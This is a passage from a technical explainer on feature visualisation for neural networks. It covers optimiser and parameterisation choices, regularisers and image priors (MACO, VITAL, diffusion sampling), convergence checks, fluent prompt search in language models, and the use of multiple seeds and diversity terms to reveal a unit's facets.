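The gradients are 1 − x₁ − 2x₂ and 1 − ½x₂ − 2x₁, so both equal 1 at the starting point (0, 0), as before. The activation has two peaks, a coarse one at (1, 0) with a = 0.5 and a fine one at (0, 2) with a = 1.

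Plain ascent without scaling, with η = 0.1, raises both waves together at first. But the gradient for x₂ falls more slowly than the gradient for x₁, and after seven steps x₁ has stalled at about 0.28. x₁ then shrinks to zero while x₂ climbs to the fine peak. With scaling, x₂ has reached only about 0.003 by the time x₁ passes 0.5. After that, the gradient for x₂ is negative, and the search ends at the coarse peak. Adam with scaling and a small learning rate ends there too. Scaling changes the peaks' basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which a search reaches each peak, but leaves the peaks where they were. The scaled search ends with half the activation of the unscaled one, so a lower final activation doesn't mean that a run has failed.

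The optimiser can matter even without separate peaks. *Probing the Probes* points out that a linear classifier on perfectly separable data has a loss with no finite minimum. Stochastic gradient descent tends towards the direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin, while Adam gives significantly different weights. Someone who visualises the resulting concept direction has therefore already chosen an optimiser for the classifier before making the image.

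Style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, used to work well almost only with variants of the VGG network. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* got appealing results from another network by representing the image with a scaled Fourier transform instead of pixels, without changing the objective. The results were judged by eye, but they suggest that some failures blamed on a network come from the optimisation.

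### The 2017 recipe and later defaults

Most images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, on Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours. At every step, before the image enters the network, the program applies these transformations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn from 1, 0.975, 1.025, 0.95 and 1.05.
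4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The transformations suppress patterns that excite the unit only at one exact position, size or angle. They make a good reference setting because many published images used them or similar ones.

Library defaults differ from the published recipe. Lucid, the code released with the article, stops after 512 steps by default, a fifth of the published number, and its default images look less saturated. Lucent, a version of Lucid for PyTorch, takes its frequencies from Lucid's code. If the user chooses pixels, it starts from noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, which is a nearly uniform image. *Probing the Probes* used Lucent with its default transformations in 2025, so the 2017 method is still in use. When a paper reports "default settings", readers need to know the library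 and its version to tell what those settings were.

A learning rate makes sense only for a given parameterisation. Fel and colleagues ran their own method for 256 steps with NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1.0. This rate cannot meaningfully be compared with the 2017 setting of 0.05 for Fourier coefficients, because Fel and colleagues' optimiser changes only phases, which are angles. Moving a phase by 1 radian shifts a wave by about a sixth of its length.

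The strength of the frequency scaling is also adjustable. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026), which uses optimised images to reveal classes hidden in a classifier, controls it with an exponent α, and larger values give smoother images. If the scale is 1/f^α, α = 1 gives the factor of 1/10 in the example above. With α = 2, the factor is 1/100, and plain ascent changes the fine wave 10,000 times more slowly than the coarse one. A unit that detects fine stripes could then produce a blank or blurry picture.

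### Does preconditioning regularise?

Olah and colleagues left open whether the preconditioner only speeds up the search or also regularises it by changing which peak it reaches. With ordinary gradient descent, images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so it hadn't converged and might eventually have reached the same peak. But with all other regularisers turned off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high frequencies, which suggests that it also regularises.

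The second observation is weaker than it looks. Without the term −2x₁x₂, the example has only one peak, at (1, 2), which any search will find if it runs long enough. With scaling and η = 0.1, 100 steps of plain ascent move x₁ almost all the way to the peak but x₂ only 5% of the way. After 2,560 steps, x₂ has moved 72% of the way. Someone who stopped at step 100 would see a smooth image and credit the parameterisation, but the regularisation would come from stopping before the fine wave had grown. With the term included, the preconditioner does determine which peak the search reaches. Real units have many peaks and real runs rarely converge, so both effects are probably present, in proportions that vary by network.

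Later results support the view that the preconditioner delays high frequencies but can't prevent them. Fel and colleagues averaged the spectra of ten Fourier-optimised images for each of 1,000 classes of a ViT and found the excess of high frequencies already mentioned. They didn't find it in older networks such as VGG. They suggest the frequency scaling stops working when a network is too deep.

They also compared Fourier coefficients with pixels, using the same ten kinds of transformation for both. One measure is the distance between the network's own activations for the optimised images and for real images of the same class. The other, FID, compares the two sets of images as distributions. Lower values are better on both measures.

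| Network | Distance, Fourier | Distance, pixels | FID, Fourier | FID, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,815 | 1,866 | 250.25 | 247.12 |
| ViT | 1,817 | 1,920 | 257.81 | 268.59 |
| ResNetV2 | 1,837 | 1,933 | 318.15 | 346.41 |

Fourier coefficients did better in five of the six comparisons, but by no more than about 8%. The gain is far smaller than the pictures in the 2017 article suggest, perhaps because the transformations had already removed much of the noise from the pixel images. Both measures give higher scores to images that look like photographs, so neither can show which parameterisation represents the unit more correctly.

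Besides noise, visualisations can suffer from repetition. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared several methods on convolutional networks and ViTs and found that class images from the Fourier method were still full of repeated patterns. Scaling the frequencies does not prevent an image from containing ten copies of a dog's eye, since each copy can be smooth.

### What to vary

The learning rate and the number of steps together limit how far the optimiser can move each parameter. Adam changes a parameter by at most about one learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.05 a Fourier coefficient can move about 26 units in 512 steps and 128 in 2,560. Halving the learning rate without doubling the steps halves that range. Too high a rate can saturate the sigmoid, whose slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 but less than 0.01 at an input of 5. A pixel that an oversized step has driven to nearly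 pure white or black then barely responds to later gradients. Trying a third of the usual rate and three times the usual rate is a quick check.

Image size matters because a larger grid of coefficients adds finer waves. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested this on a model that predicts brain activity from images, targeting its fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. They compared a search at full resolution with one that began on a 64 × 64 grid and moved up to 128 and then 256. Starting small raised selectivity from 3.59 to 13.33, where selectivity is the predicted activation of the target region divided by the average over the other regions. They attribute this to the search committing to a broad structure before fine waves become available.

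The size of that improvement is somewhat suspect, because a ratio with a denominator close to zero can jump several-fold when little has changed in the target region. In the paper's main run, some of the predicted activations of the other six regions are negative and the average is about 0.006, so the same ratio is about 55 with a target activation of only 0.339. The main run used the 64 × 64 grid throughout because the three-stage version was not clearly better in greyscale. Unlike frequency scaling, a small grid sets a hard limit, because the search can't produce waves that the grid leaves out, however long it runs.

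Bladon and Bent also compared colour with greyscale. The activations were almost equal, at 0.343 for colour and 0.339 for greyscale, but the colour image had a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture over the face. With three times as many numbers to change, the optimiser could raise the activation in more ways that didn't improve the face. A second run in greyscale is useful unless the unit depends on colour.

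Because the settings interact, a random search over combinations can find usable settings faster than changing one at a time. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* tried 300 combinations of regulariser settings and kept four, each of which produced gorillas in a different style. Choosing by eye favours settings that produce what the viewer hoped to see, so it is safer to tune the settings on one group of units and then keep them fixed for the units a claim is about.

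### Checking convergence

A usable log contains the activation at regular intervals, the learning rate, the number of steps, the image size, the parameterisation and the library version. The activation should be measured on the untransformed image, or on the same few transformations each time, because random shifts and rotations make it vary even when the image has stopped changing. For its default channel objective, Lucent minimises the negative of the channel's mean activation, so in a successful run the loss falls as the activation rises.

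Activation often grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so nearly every run looks flat by the end if it is checked at fixed intervals. A better test is to save the image and the activation each time the step count doubles, at steps 320, 640, 1,280 and 2,560. If the last doubling added about as much activation as the one before, the run hasn't converged.

An unconverged image is typically pale and low in contrast, with soft blobs of colour and perhaps a faint version of the pattern. With Fourier coefficients it looks smooth rather than noisy, because the coarse waves come first, and a reader can easily take it for evidence that the unit detects something vague. Other problems have their own signs:

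| Activation | Image | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still rising with each doubling | Pale, soft, blurred | Too few steps | Continue from the saved state |
| Flat from the first step | Still the starting noise | No gradient, or a tiny learning rate | Read the unit before the ReLU, or raise the rate |
| Jumps up and down on a fixed image test | Harsh, with many pure black or white pixels | Learning rate too high | Restart with a lower rate |
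| High and flat | Static or a fine grid | Convergence to a high-frequency pattern | Use Fourier coefficients, a smaller grid or transformations |

Images made with different settings can't be ranked by their final activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the transformations from the Fourier method on FlexiViT, the average logit rose from 3.22 to 12.4, but the FID worsened from 259.0 to 312.5. Bladon and Bent found that even among runs with identical settings, the clearest face did not have the highest activation. Their repeated runs with the same seed also drifted apart because their graphics card's half-precision arithmetic was not exactly repeatable, so it is worth saving the image along with the settings.

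## Choosing regularisers and image priors

Scaling the Fourier coefficients delays high frequencies but does not prevent them, so most searches also use a regulariser, which changes the objective or restricts the images the search can reach. *Feature Visualization* places regularisers on a scale from weak to strong. An unregularised search, at the weak end, produces static. A very strong regulariser produces images that resemble dataset examples and share their misleading correlations, such as the branch under the bird. In between, images become more natural as the regulariser gets stronger, but more of their content may come from the regulariser.

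### Smoothing and random transformations

Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Using it as the penalty R(x) discourages speckle. Some programs sum absolute differences and others sum squared differences. With absolute differences, an edge that goes from black (0) to white (1) within one pixel adds 1 to the penalty, and so does a ramp that takes ten pixels. With squared differences, the edge still adds 1 but the ramp adds only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the search favours soft transitions. Absolute differences preserve sharp edges better but favour flat patches of a single colour, which can make a texture detector look like a detector of simple shapes.

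Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Suppose each step adds 1 to the contrast of every wave, and the blur then keeps 99% of a coarse wave's contrast and 50% of a fine one's. The coarse wave levels off at a contrast of 99 and the fine one at 1. Blurring therefore limits how much contrast the fine wave can reach, whereas frequency scaling slows its growth. Both methods remove edges and fine textures along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages mainly neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges somewhat better.

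With random transformations, the search maximises the unit's average activation over small shifts, rotations and changes of size. If stripes repeat every two pixels, a one-pixel shift swaps the light and dark stripes. For a unit whose activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, this reverses the stripes' effect, so their average effect over the two positions is zero. A wave that repeats every 64 pixels can keep 99.5% of its effect after the same shift.

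The same shifts suppress real sensitivity to position. The first-layer ViT feature mentioned earlier detects corners only when they lie neatly within the patch grid. With shifts, it would lose much of its activation, and its optimised image might not contain a corner.

### Fixing the frequency content

Fel and colleagues replaced the frequency penalty with a hard constraint in their method MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation. Each Fourier coefficient can be written as z = r·exp(iφ), where the magnitude r is the strength of the wave and φ is its phase. MACO then works as follows:

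1. For each frequency, average r over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet. Every later run reuses these averages.
2. Start with random phases.
3. Compute the image x = F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ)), where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform.
4. Add random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, cut out a random crop averaging 25% of the image, and resize it to fit the network.
5. Compute the gradient of the activation, change φ, leave r alone, and return to step 3.

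The method needs no λ, and the optimiser changes half as many numbers. Fel and colleagues optimise phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects more by phase than by magnitude. Fine noise can't build up during the search, because step 5 never makes a wave stronger, but the optimiser can still line up the crests of fine waves to form a sharp edge.

The constraint also gives every image from step 3 the same total contrast, whatever the unit, because the squared magnitudes determine that contrast. If waves close to the stripes a unit responds to most strongly carry 1% of the squared contrast in the averaged spectrum, they carry 1% in the unit's MACO image too. The other 99% has to appear somewhere in the image, even if the unit doesn't respond to it. MACO therefore comes with a transparency map, which averages the gradient's size at each pixel over the run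 and hides the places where it stayed small. Fel and colleagues also concede that showing a feature the network shouldn't rely on may require an image with an unnatural spectrum.

### Two scores for naturalness, and the MACO ablation

FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares a set of optimised images with a set of real ones. A separate classifier, Inception v3, turns every image into a vector of features. Each set then has a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and

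FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. Means of 0 and 3 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 give 9 + 1 = 10. FIDs are comparable only if they use the same features and similar numbers of images, since small sets tend to give values that are too high.

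The plausibility score is the activation distance used in the earlier comparison of Fourier coefficients with pixels. It measures how far each optimised image is from the nearest real image of its class. Lower is better for both scores.

MACO's plausibility scores were 1,473 on FlexiViT, 1,097 on ViT and 1,248 on ResNetV2, 19% to 40% lower than the Fourier method's. Its FIDs were only 2% to 8% lower. Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48% to 97% of MACO images and 20% to 64% of Fourier images, depending on the pair of networks. People also predicted the networks' behaviour better with MACO images.

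The ablation on FlexiViT removed one component after another:

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency map | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier, complete | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

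(The paper prints the FID changes for crops and noise with a minus sign, but the values themselves rise. The plausibility scores are also on a different scale from those in the main comparison, so only scores within one table can be compared.)

The Fourier method reaches a much higher logit but a worse FID without its transformations, and MACO shows the same pattern without its crops and noise. Within each method, weaker regularisation produced stronger activation but less natural images. A better method can improve both, as complete MACO beats the complete Fourier method on logit and FID.

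The table also suggests that MACO's crops matter more than the magnitude constraint it is named after. Without crops or noise, fixing the magnitudes gives a slightly worse FID than leaving them free (324.5 versus 312.5) and only a modest advantage in plausibility. Adding crops gives the largest single improvement in FID. Fixed magnitudes may still matter in combination with crops, but this ablation covers only one network and doesn't include the Fourier method with MACO's crops.

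### Matching the activations of real images

MACO copies one statistic from photographs, while VITAL (Görgün and colleagues) copies many more. VITAL optimises the image so that the distribution of activations in several earlier layers resembles the distribution produced by a set of real reference images. Its objective contains no term for the unit's activation.

It compares the distributions by sorting, separately for each channel:

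1. Sort each reference image's activations from lowest to highest, ignoring their positions.
2. Average the sorted lists over the reference images.
3. Rank the activations of the optimised image, and give each position the value of the same rank from the averaged list as its target.
4. Use the mean squared difference between activations and targets as the loss.

Suppose a channel that detects eyes has activations of 5, 1, 4 and 0 at four positions in the optimised image, and the averaged list is 0, 0, 1, 5. The targets for those positions are then 5, 0, 1 and 0. The loss is (0 + 1 + 9 + 0)/4 = 2.5, and nearly all of it comes from the second eye, at the third position, where the activation should fall from 4 to 1. VITAL suppresses repeated patterns in this way. Since step 1 discards the positions, the loss barely controls how parts are arranged, and the paper's failure cases include ambulances,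 vacuum cleaners and a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure.

For a class unit, the reference set is 50 random training images of the class. For an inner unit, it is the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. Those patches may contain things that don't affect the unit's response, such as grass behind a bird's beak. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response, before matching. The estimates come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the response back through the network. When Görgün and colleagues applied relevance to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image mainly showed the cap and the colour of its spore print. Without relevance, it also showed the rest of the mushroom, which made the mushroom easier to recognise but included parts with low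 estimated relevance.

The VITAL paper compares its method with MACO on three scores. Accuracy is how often the network under study assigns the image to the intended class. FID uses features from ResNet50, so the values can't be compared with Fel and colleagues' figures. The CLIP score is how often CLIP picks the right class name.

| Network | Accuracy, MACO | Accuracy, VITAL | FID, MACO | FID, VITAL | CLIP, MACO | CLIP, VITAL |
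|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.43% | 99.90% | 360.74 | 58.79 | 12.87% | 66.62% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.07% | 99.97% | 369.64 | 88.63 | 7.20% | 63.53% |
| DenseNet121 | 9.20% | 99.93% | 418.60 | 79.40 | 9.33% | 58.70% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.33% | 99.80% | 371.54 | 128.02 | 3.93% | 68.17% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.87% | 89.60% | 280.77 | 174.31 | 17.53% | 55.97% |

The gaps are very large, and VITAL also did best in the paper's user studies. But VITAL starts from photographs of the right class and optimises for similarity to them, so low FIDs are almost guaranteed. On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL images more often than real photographs that the network had classified correctly (68.17% against 64.78%). This suggests that an image can be more typical of its class than a photograph, which is an odd goal for finding out what the *network* uses.

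MACO's accuracy is surprisingly low, given that its images are optimised to raise the logit that decides the class. A likely reason is that the network receives only crops during optimisation but presumably receives the whole image for scoring, where every object looks smaller. This would also explain why accuracy on ResNet50 fell to 2.10% when the MACO images were 1,024 pixels wide instead of 224. The crops may also cause repetition, because each one has to activate the unit on its own. Görgün and colleagues used the same crops for their Fourier baseline, so their comparison doesn't show how repetitive that baseline would be with the 2017 transformations.

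One test on 90 inner units of ResNet50 compared activations on optimised images with activations on the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. The probability that a randomly chosen optimised image activated the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The Fourier method and MACO both maximise activation, yet their images usually activated the units less than the photographs did. This is again consistent with a mismatch between the images optimised during the search and those given to the network for scoring.

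In VITAL's ablations on ResNet50, matching only an early block gave colours and textures, and deeper blocks added shape but also high-frequency noise. Matching the first and last blocks was enough for good images, though the final version uses all five. The paper shows the effects of layers and of extra smoothing penalties only as pictures, so there are no scores to check these judgements.

In the experiments on reference images, using 5 references instead of 50 improved FID from 58.79 to 40.30 but lowered the CLIP score from 66.62% to 57.60%, so which images are better depends on the measure. Adding 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set raised FID to 113.30 and lowered the CLIP score to 47.30%. The network's accuracy stayed at 99.93%, so it did not reveal that the reference set was wrong. If every reference photograph of a class contained grass, the generated image would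 probably contain grass too, whether or not grass was needed to activate the class unit.

### Generative models as priors

The strongest priors come from models trained to generate images. In older methods, the optimiser changes the input of a generator, such as a GAN, instead of changing the image directly. Every result looks fairly natural because the search can reach only images that the generator can make. *Feature Visualization* calls these visualisations the most photorealistic, but warns that it may be unclear which parts come from the network being visualised and which from the prior.

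Zhou and colleagues object to hand-made constraints on the same ground, that every regulariser assumes something about real images. A total variation penalty, for example, assumes that images are smooth. They also object to searching for the peak of a probability distribution. If images were made of 12,288 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image would be uniform grey, with every number 0. Yet random draws would lie about √12,288 ≈ 111 away from it and look nothing like it. The most probable "natural" image with a high activation can be just as untypical.

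They therefore propose drawing many images from the distribution proportional to p(x)·exp(βs(x)). Among all distributions with a given average activation, this one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small denoising steps. At each step, the sampler predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the feature's activation on that prediction, and adds a multiple of the gradient to the ordinary denoising step. The exact correction is unknown, so the samples follow the intended distribution only approximately.

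Zhou and colleagues tested the EnergyDPS sampler on 100 features of the image model DINOv3, at roughly equal activations. It scored 0.5791 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, against 0.4228 for a baseline they call MACO. This baseline may not be Fel and colleagues' MACO, because Zhou and colleagues expand the acronym differently and describe the method as direct pixel optimisation.

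When Zhou and colleagues swapped in a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, QualiCLIP fell to 0.4790 and NRQM, another quality measure, barely changed, from 6.7821 to 6.7421. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. The result also weakens their scores as evidence, because a prior trained only on faces must be wrong for most features of a general image model, yet it still beat the MACO baseline on both measures. Image-quality scores therefore mostly reflect the use of a diffusion prior, even an unsuitable one.

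A further experiment shows how much the prior can decide. They added a second term, ηf(x), that rewarded similarity to a text about a great white shark. This is mathematically the same as changing the prior, since

p(x)·exp(βs(x) + ηf(x)) = [p(x)·exp(ηf(x))]·exp(βs(x))

Four samples had nearly equal feature activations, between 16.1 and 17.7, but their similarity to the shark text ranged from 4.2 to 40.8, and their subject matter changed markedly with that similarity. A high activation is therefore not evidence that an image's subject comes from the feature.

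Text-based priors can also exclude the right image. DEXTER, for example, searches for ordinary words to prompt a text-to-image model. On a feature that seems to respond to wing-like patterns, it reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15.

The strength β matters as much as the prior. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, as average activation rose from 6.17 to 10.28 to 16.17, the distance from unguided samples rose from 29.7 to 49.47 to 64.66, measured by KID, a relative of FID. Another feature's apparent meaning changed with activation. Its images showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, at low activations and a tennis ball at high activations, so someone who looked only at the strongest images would have missed the court.

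### The same trade-off in text

Language models offer a useful comparison because the fluency of a text is easier to score than the naturalness of an image. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched for prompts t that maximise

f(t) − λ·H(t)

where f(t) is the activation and H(t) is the average cross-entropy, which measures how surprising a language model finds each next token (a word or piece of a word). Text has no small pixel changes to make, so the search swaps one token at a time and uses gradients to shortlist replacements. It keeps eight prompts, each the best found for one value of λ between 0.1 and 10. Together they trace the best fluency available at each level of activation.

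One test looked for prompts that would make the language model Pythia-12B predict "dog" without using that word. The score was the logit of "dog" minus that of its closest rival, and fluency was measured by perplexity, exp(H), which is lower for more fluent text. The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" scored −1.58 at a perplexity of 72. Ending it with "your" instead of "a" raised the score to 0.97 and the perplexity to 91. A different prompt, starting with "canine not running", scored 3.59 at a perplexity of 341. The highest-scoring prompt, at 4.62, had a perplexity of 18,840 and contained a string of fragments after "canine reading". Thompson and colleagues estimate that prompts with a perplexity of up to about 400 are still within the normal range for text of this length. Most of the gain therefore came before the prompts became gibberish.

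A reference to animals remains in the higher-scoring prompts when λ changes, but the word "your", which might suggest that the model is representing pets, disappears. This comparison needs care because the prompts came from two runs, and results can vary widely between runs. In 60 runs on one neuron with different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

A strong prior can also hide some of that neuron's behaviour. The neuron responds to phrases that introduce examples, and the search found that "exmaple" and combinations such as "i.e. for example" excite it too. The combinations suggest that it adds up evidence from several phrases, which ordinary text would rarely reveal. At activations below 5, it also responds to many unrelated prompts, so strong activation again shows only part of what it does.

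*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) changes the penalty during the search. Its weight, λ, starts low and rises along an S-shaped curve to a maximum, so the search favours activation first and fluency later. Users can also set a cross-entropy threshold below which a prompt receives no penalty, which stops the search from further optimising text that is already fluent. An image search could vary its penalty in the same way, but the final λ would then describe only the last part of the run.

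### Varying the strength of one regulariser

The danger of choosing settings by eye applies to regularisers too. An essay by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that such tuning is fine for exploring a network but can't test whether its units have meanings that people can understand. For a claim about a particular unit, the procedure could be:

1. Write the claim down in a form that an image can contradict, such as "the unit responds to fur, with or without eyes".
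2. Pick one regulariser with an adjustable strength, such as total variation, and fix everything else.
3. Use a few *other* units from the same layer to find the range. It should run from images that are mostly noise to images that hardly activate their units. Adjust it to the scale of the target unit's activations.
4. Choose about eight strengths, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. From 0.1 to 10, each is about 1.9 times the one before.
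5. Run several seeds at each strength, and record the activation on the untransformed image along with the image itself.
6. Ask someone who doesn't know the strengths to mark whether each image fits the claim.
7. Set aside images that activate the unit much less than its strongest dataset examples do, and images too noisy to judge. Keep only the parts of the claim that hold across the remaining strengths.

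If fur appears at every regularisation strength tested but eyes appear at only three neighbouring strengths, the visualisations support a claim about fur, but the eyes remain a guess. When the content changes steadily with activation, as it did from tennis court to tennis ball, the claim should state the activation level at which it holds.

This test cannot detect anything the regulariser adds at every strength. For example, a diffusion model trained only on faces could add faces to every image at any β. MACO has no strength to vary. It is therefore worth repeating the test with a different kind of regulariser, such as random transformations if the first was a diffusion prior, because the two are unlikely to add the same thing.

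## Repeating the optimisation from different starting points

Testing a regulariser at several strengths requires several seeds at each strength, because a single run finds only one of the images the search could have reached.

### One objective with several peaks

An objective is non-convex if, roughly speaking, a search that always climbs can end at different peaks depending on where it starts. In the earlier two-wave example, plain gradient ascent from x₁ = x₂ = 0 ended at the fine peak. If the coarse wave starts at 0.2 instead, the same search ends at the coarse peak, where the activation is only half as high. Near the origin, starts with x₂ < 0.88x₁ − 0.09 lead to the coarse peak, and the rest lead to the fine one. If both starting strengths are drawn at random between 0 and 0.2, about 10% of seeds lead to the coarse peak. These shares depend on the basins of attraction, so a peak that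 few seeds reach may still be important for the unit.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, found signs of separate peaks in a real classifier. They blended two photographs in different proportions and started a search from each blend. For the class "ostrich", they blended a photograph of ostrich heads against a blue sky with one of ostriches on a distant plain, and the searches produced one kind of picture or the other rather than a mixture. For "fishing reel", the two starts closest to a photograph of a distant fisherman led to a close-up of a reel, and the fisherman appeared only from the third blend onwards.

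The seed usually sets both the starting noise and the random transformations, but results can differ even with the same seed. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* ran the optimisation six times per class from the same noise image with identical settings and got similar but not identical images. Running one seed two or three times shows how much of the variation is not caused by the starting noise.

### What a difference between runs can mean

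If ten runs for one unit produce ten different images, some of the runs may have failed, the images may differ in details that don't affect the unit, or the unit may respond to several distinct kinds of image.

| Explanation | Activations | Distances between images | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | Some runs end well below the best | Large, without clear groups | Images from the low runs resemble none of them |
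| Irrelevant detail | All similar | Large in pixels, small in a perceptual or activation-based measure | One kind of image, which varies in the same detail |
| Several facets | Similar within each facet | Small within groups, large between them | Several kinds, which match the groups |

A facet with a low peak, such as the coarse one above, is easy to mistake for a poor search. Continuing the runs that ended at a low activation helps to tell the two apart. If the activation keeps rising, the search had stopped too early. If it stays flat, the run may have found a weaker facet or be stuck at a peak made of noise. Real images of the same kind should activate the unit to some extent if the facet is real, but they won't reproduce a peak made of noise.

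Runs can agree even when a unit responds strongly to many different images. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues notes that searches from different random images often converge to similar results, even though units can have several facets. Cadena and colleagues explain how this happens with a model of a complex cell, a type of brain cell that responds to stripes of a certain width and angle wherever the light and dark bands fall. In their model, the response stays above 80% of its maximum at every position of the bands but is slightly higher at one. Four of six runs ended at that best image. Someone who saw only those four would wrongly conclude that the cell needs the bands in one exact place.

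### Rewarding different images

One remedy is to optimise several images together and reward differences between them. The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* compares images by their Gram matrices. For image a, the entry for channels i and j is

Gᵃ[i, j] = Σ over all positions of (activation of channel i × activation of channel j)

The entry is large if the two channels are strongly active in the same places. Writing each matrix out as one long vector gᵃ, the diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities over all pairs of different images:

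C = − Σ (gᵃ · gᵇ) / (‖gᵃ‖ ‖gᵇ‖)

The search then maximises the activations of all the images plus a multiple of C.

For example, suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, one for curves and one for eyes. If two identical images have a curve activation of 2 and an eye activation of 0 at both positions, then g = (8, 0, 0, 0) for each and their similarity is 1. Adding an eye with an activation of 2 at one position of the second image changes its vector to (8, 4, 4, 4) and lowers the similarity to 0.76. Moving the eye to the other position doesn't change the similarity, because the Gram matrix discards positions.

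Optimising an image for one unit in GoogLeNet's mixed4a layer without the diversity term produced eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. For the unit in mixed4e that responds to both animals and cars, optimising with the term produced cats, foxes and car bodies in separate images.

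Penalising similarity between the images can add unrelated artefacts, such as the eyes in the article's example. As the calculation above shows, an added eye lowers the similarity and so raises the objective, whether or not it affects the unit. The images therefore provide stronger evidence about what a unit doesn't need than about what it does. An image without eyes that strongly activates the fur unit shows that the unit doesn't need eyes, but eyes in an image may be there only because the other images lack them. Erasing the eyes and measuring the activation again would show whether they affect the unit.

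Because C adds up the similarities of all pairs, it can also give a better score to a set with duplicates than to one without. With four images there are six pairs. One identical pair and five pairs with a similarity of 0.2 add up to 2.0, which is lower and therefore better than the 2.1 from six pairs at 0.35. Cadena and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the smallest distance between any two images. Suppose six images show the complex cell's stripes, three at a phase of 0° and three at 180°. The average phase difference over all pairs is 108°, the same as for six images with evenly spaced phases. The smallest difference is 0° in the first set and 60° in the second, so only the minimum favours the set that covers the whole range.

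They measure distance by the activations in the layer before the unit, and set the weight λ of the diversity term as follows:

1. Try weights from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time.
2. Record the average activation of the images at each weight.
3. Keep the largest λ at which that average stays above 90% of the maximum, a threshold they chose by looking at results.

For the 256 units tested in one layer of VGG-19, this increased the smallest distance between images at least twofold, and up to a hundredfold, compared with random starts alone. The images varied much less for a network with the same architecture but random weights, so the variation must have come from VGG-19's training. One unit responded to a dark grid regardless of the position and angle of its lines. Another required a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field, but the shape's size and colour could vary.

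The threshold applies to the average, so a set of images can pass even if one falls far below it. For example, five images at 100% of the maximum and one at 40% average 90%. Checking each image separately would catch this.

### Starting from clusters of photographs

Multifaceted feature visualisation takes its starting images from real photographs instead of rewarding differences. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to CaffeNet, an older image classifier, in these steps:

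1. Collect photographs for the unit. For a class unit, these are the roughly 1,300 training images of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the 1,000 images or patches, out of 50,000 validation images, that activate it most.
2. Record a vector of activations for each one. For class units this is the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer, fc7.
3. Reduce each vector to 50 numbers with PCA, and then to two with t-SNE, which gives a map of the photographs.
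4. Divide the map into k = 10 clusters with k-means, which places k centres and assigns each point to the nearest one.
5. Average the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest to each centre.
6. Start activation maximisation from each of the ten blurry averages.

The results for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The results for "grocery store" included rows of produce and a shop front.

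The user sets k by hand, and the method returns ten images even for a unit with one facet. The number of images therefore doesn't show how many facets the unit has, and Nguyen and colleagues call finding the true number an open problem. The clusters also reflect differences between the photographs more than differences in what the unit responds to. Two groups of pepper photographs can lie far apart on the map because one shows the peppers on a cutting board, even if cutting boards have no effect on the "bell pepper" unit. Both t-SNE and k-means normally start at random, so a different seed can regroup the photographs before the image optimisation begins.

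*The Mind's Eye* (2021) depends on its map even more. It weights the activations of the ten points nearest to each cluster centre, with weights that fall exponentially with distance on the map, and uses the weighted activations as a target for the search. A distorted map would therefore distort the objective as well as the starting image.

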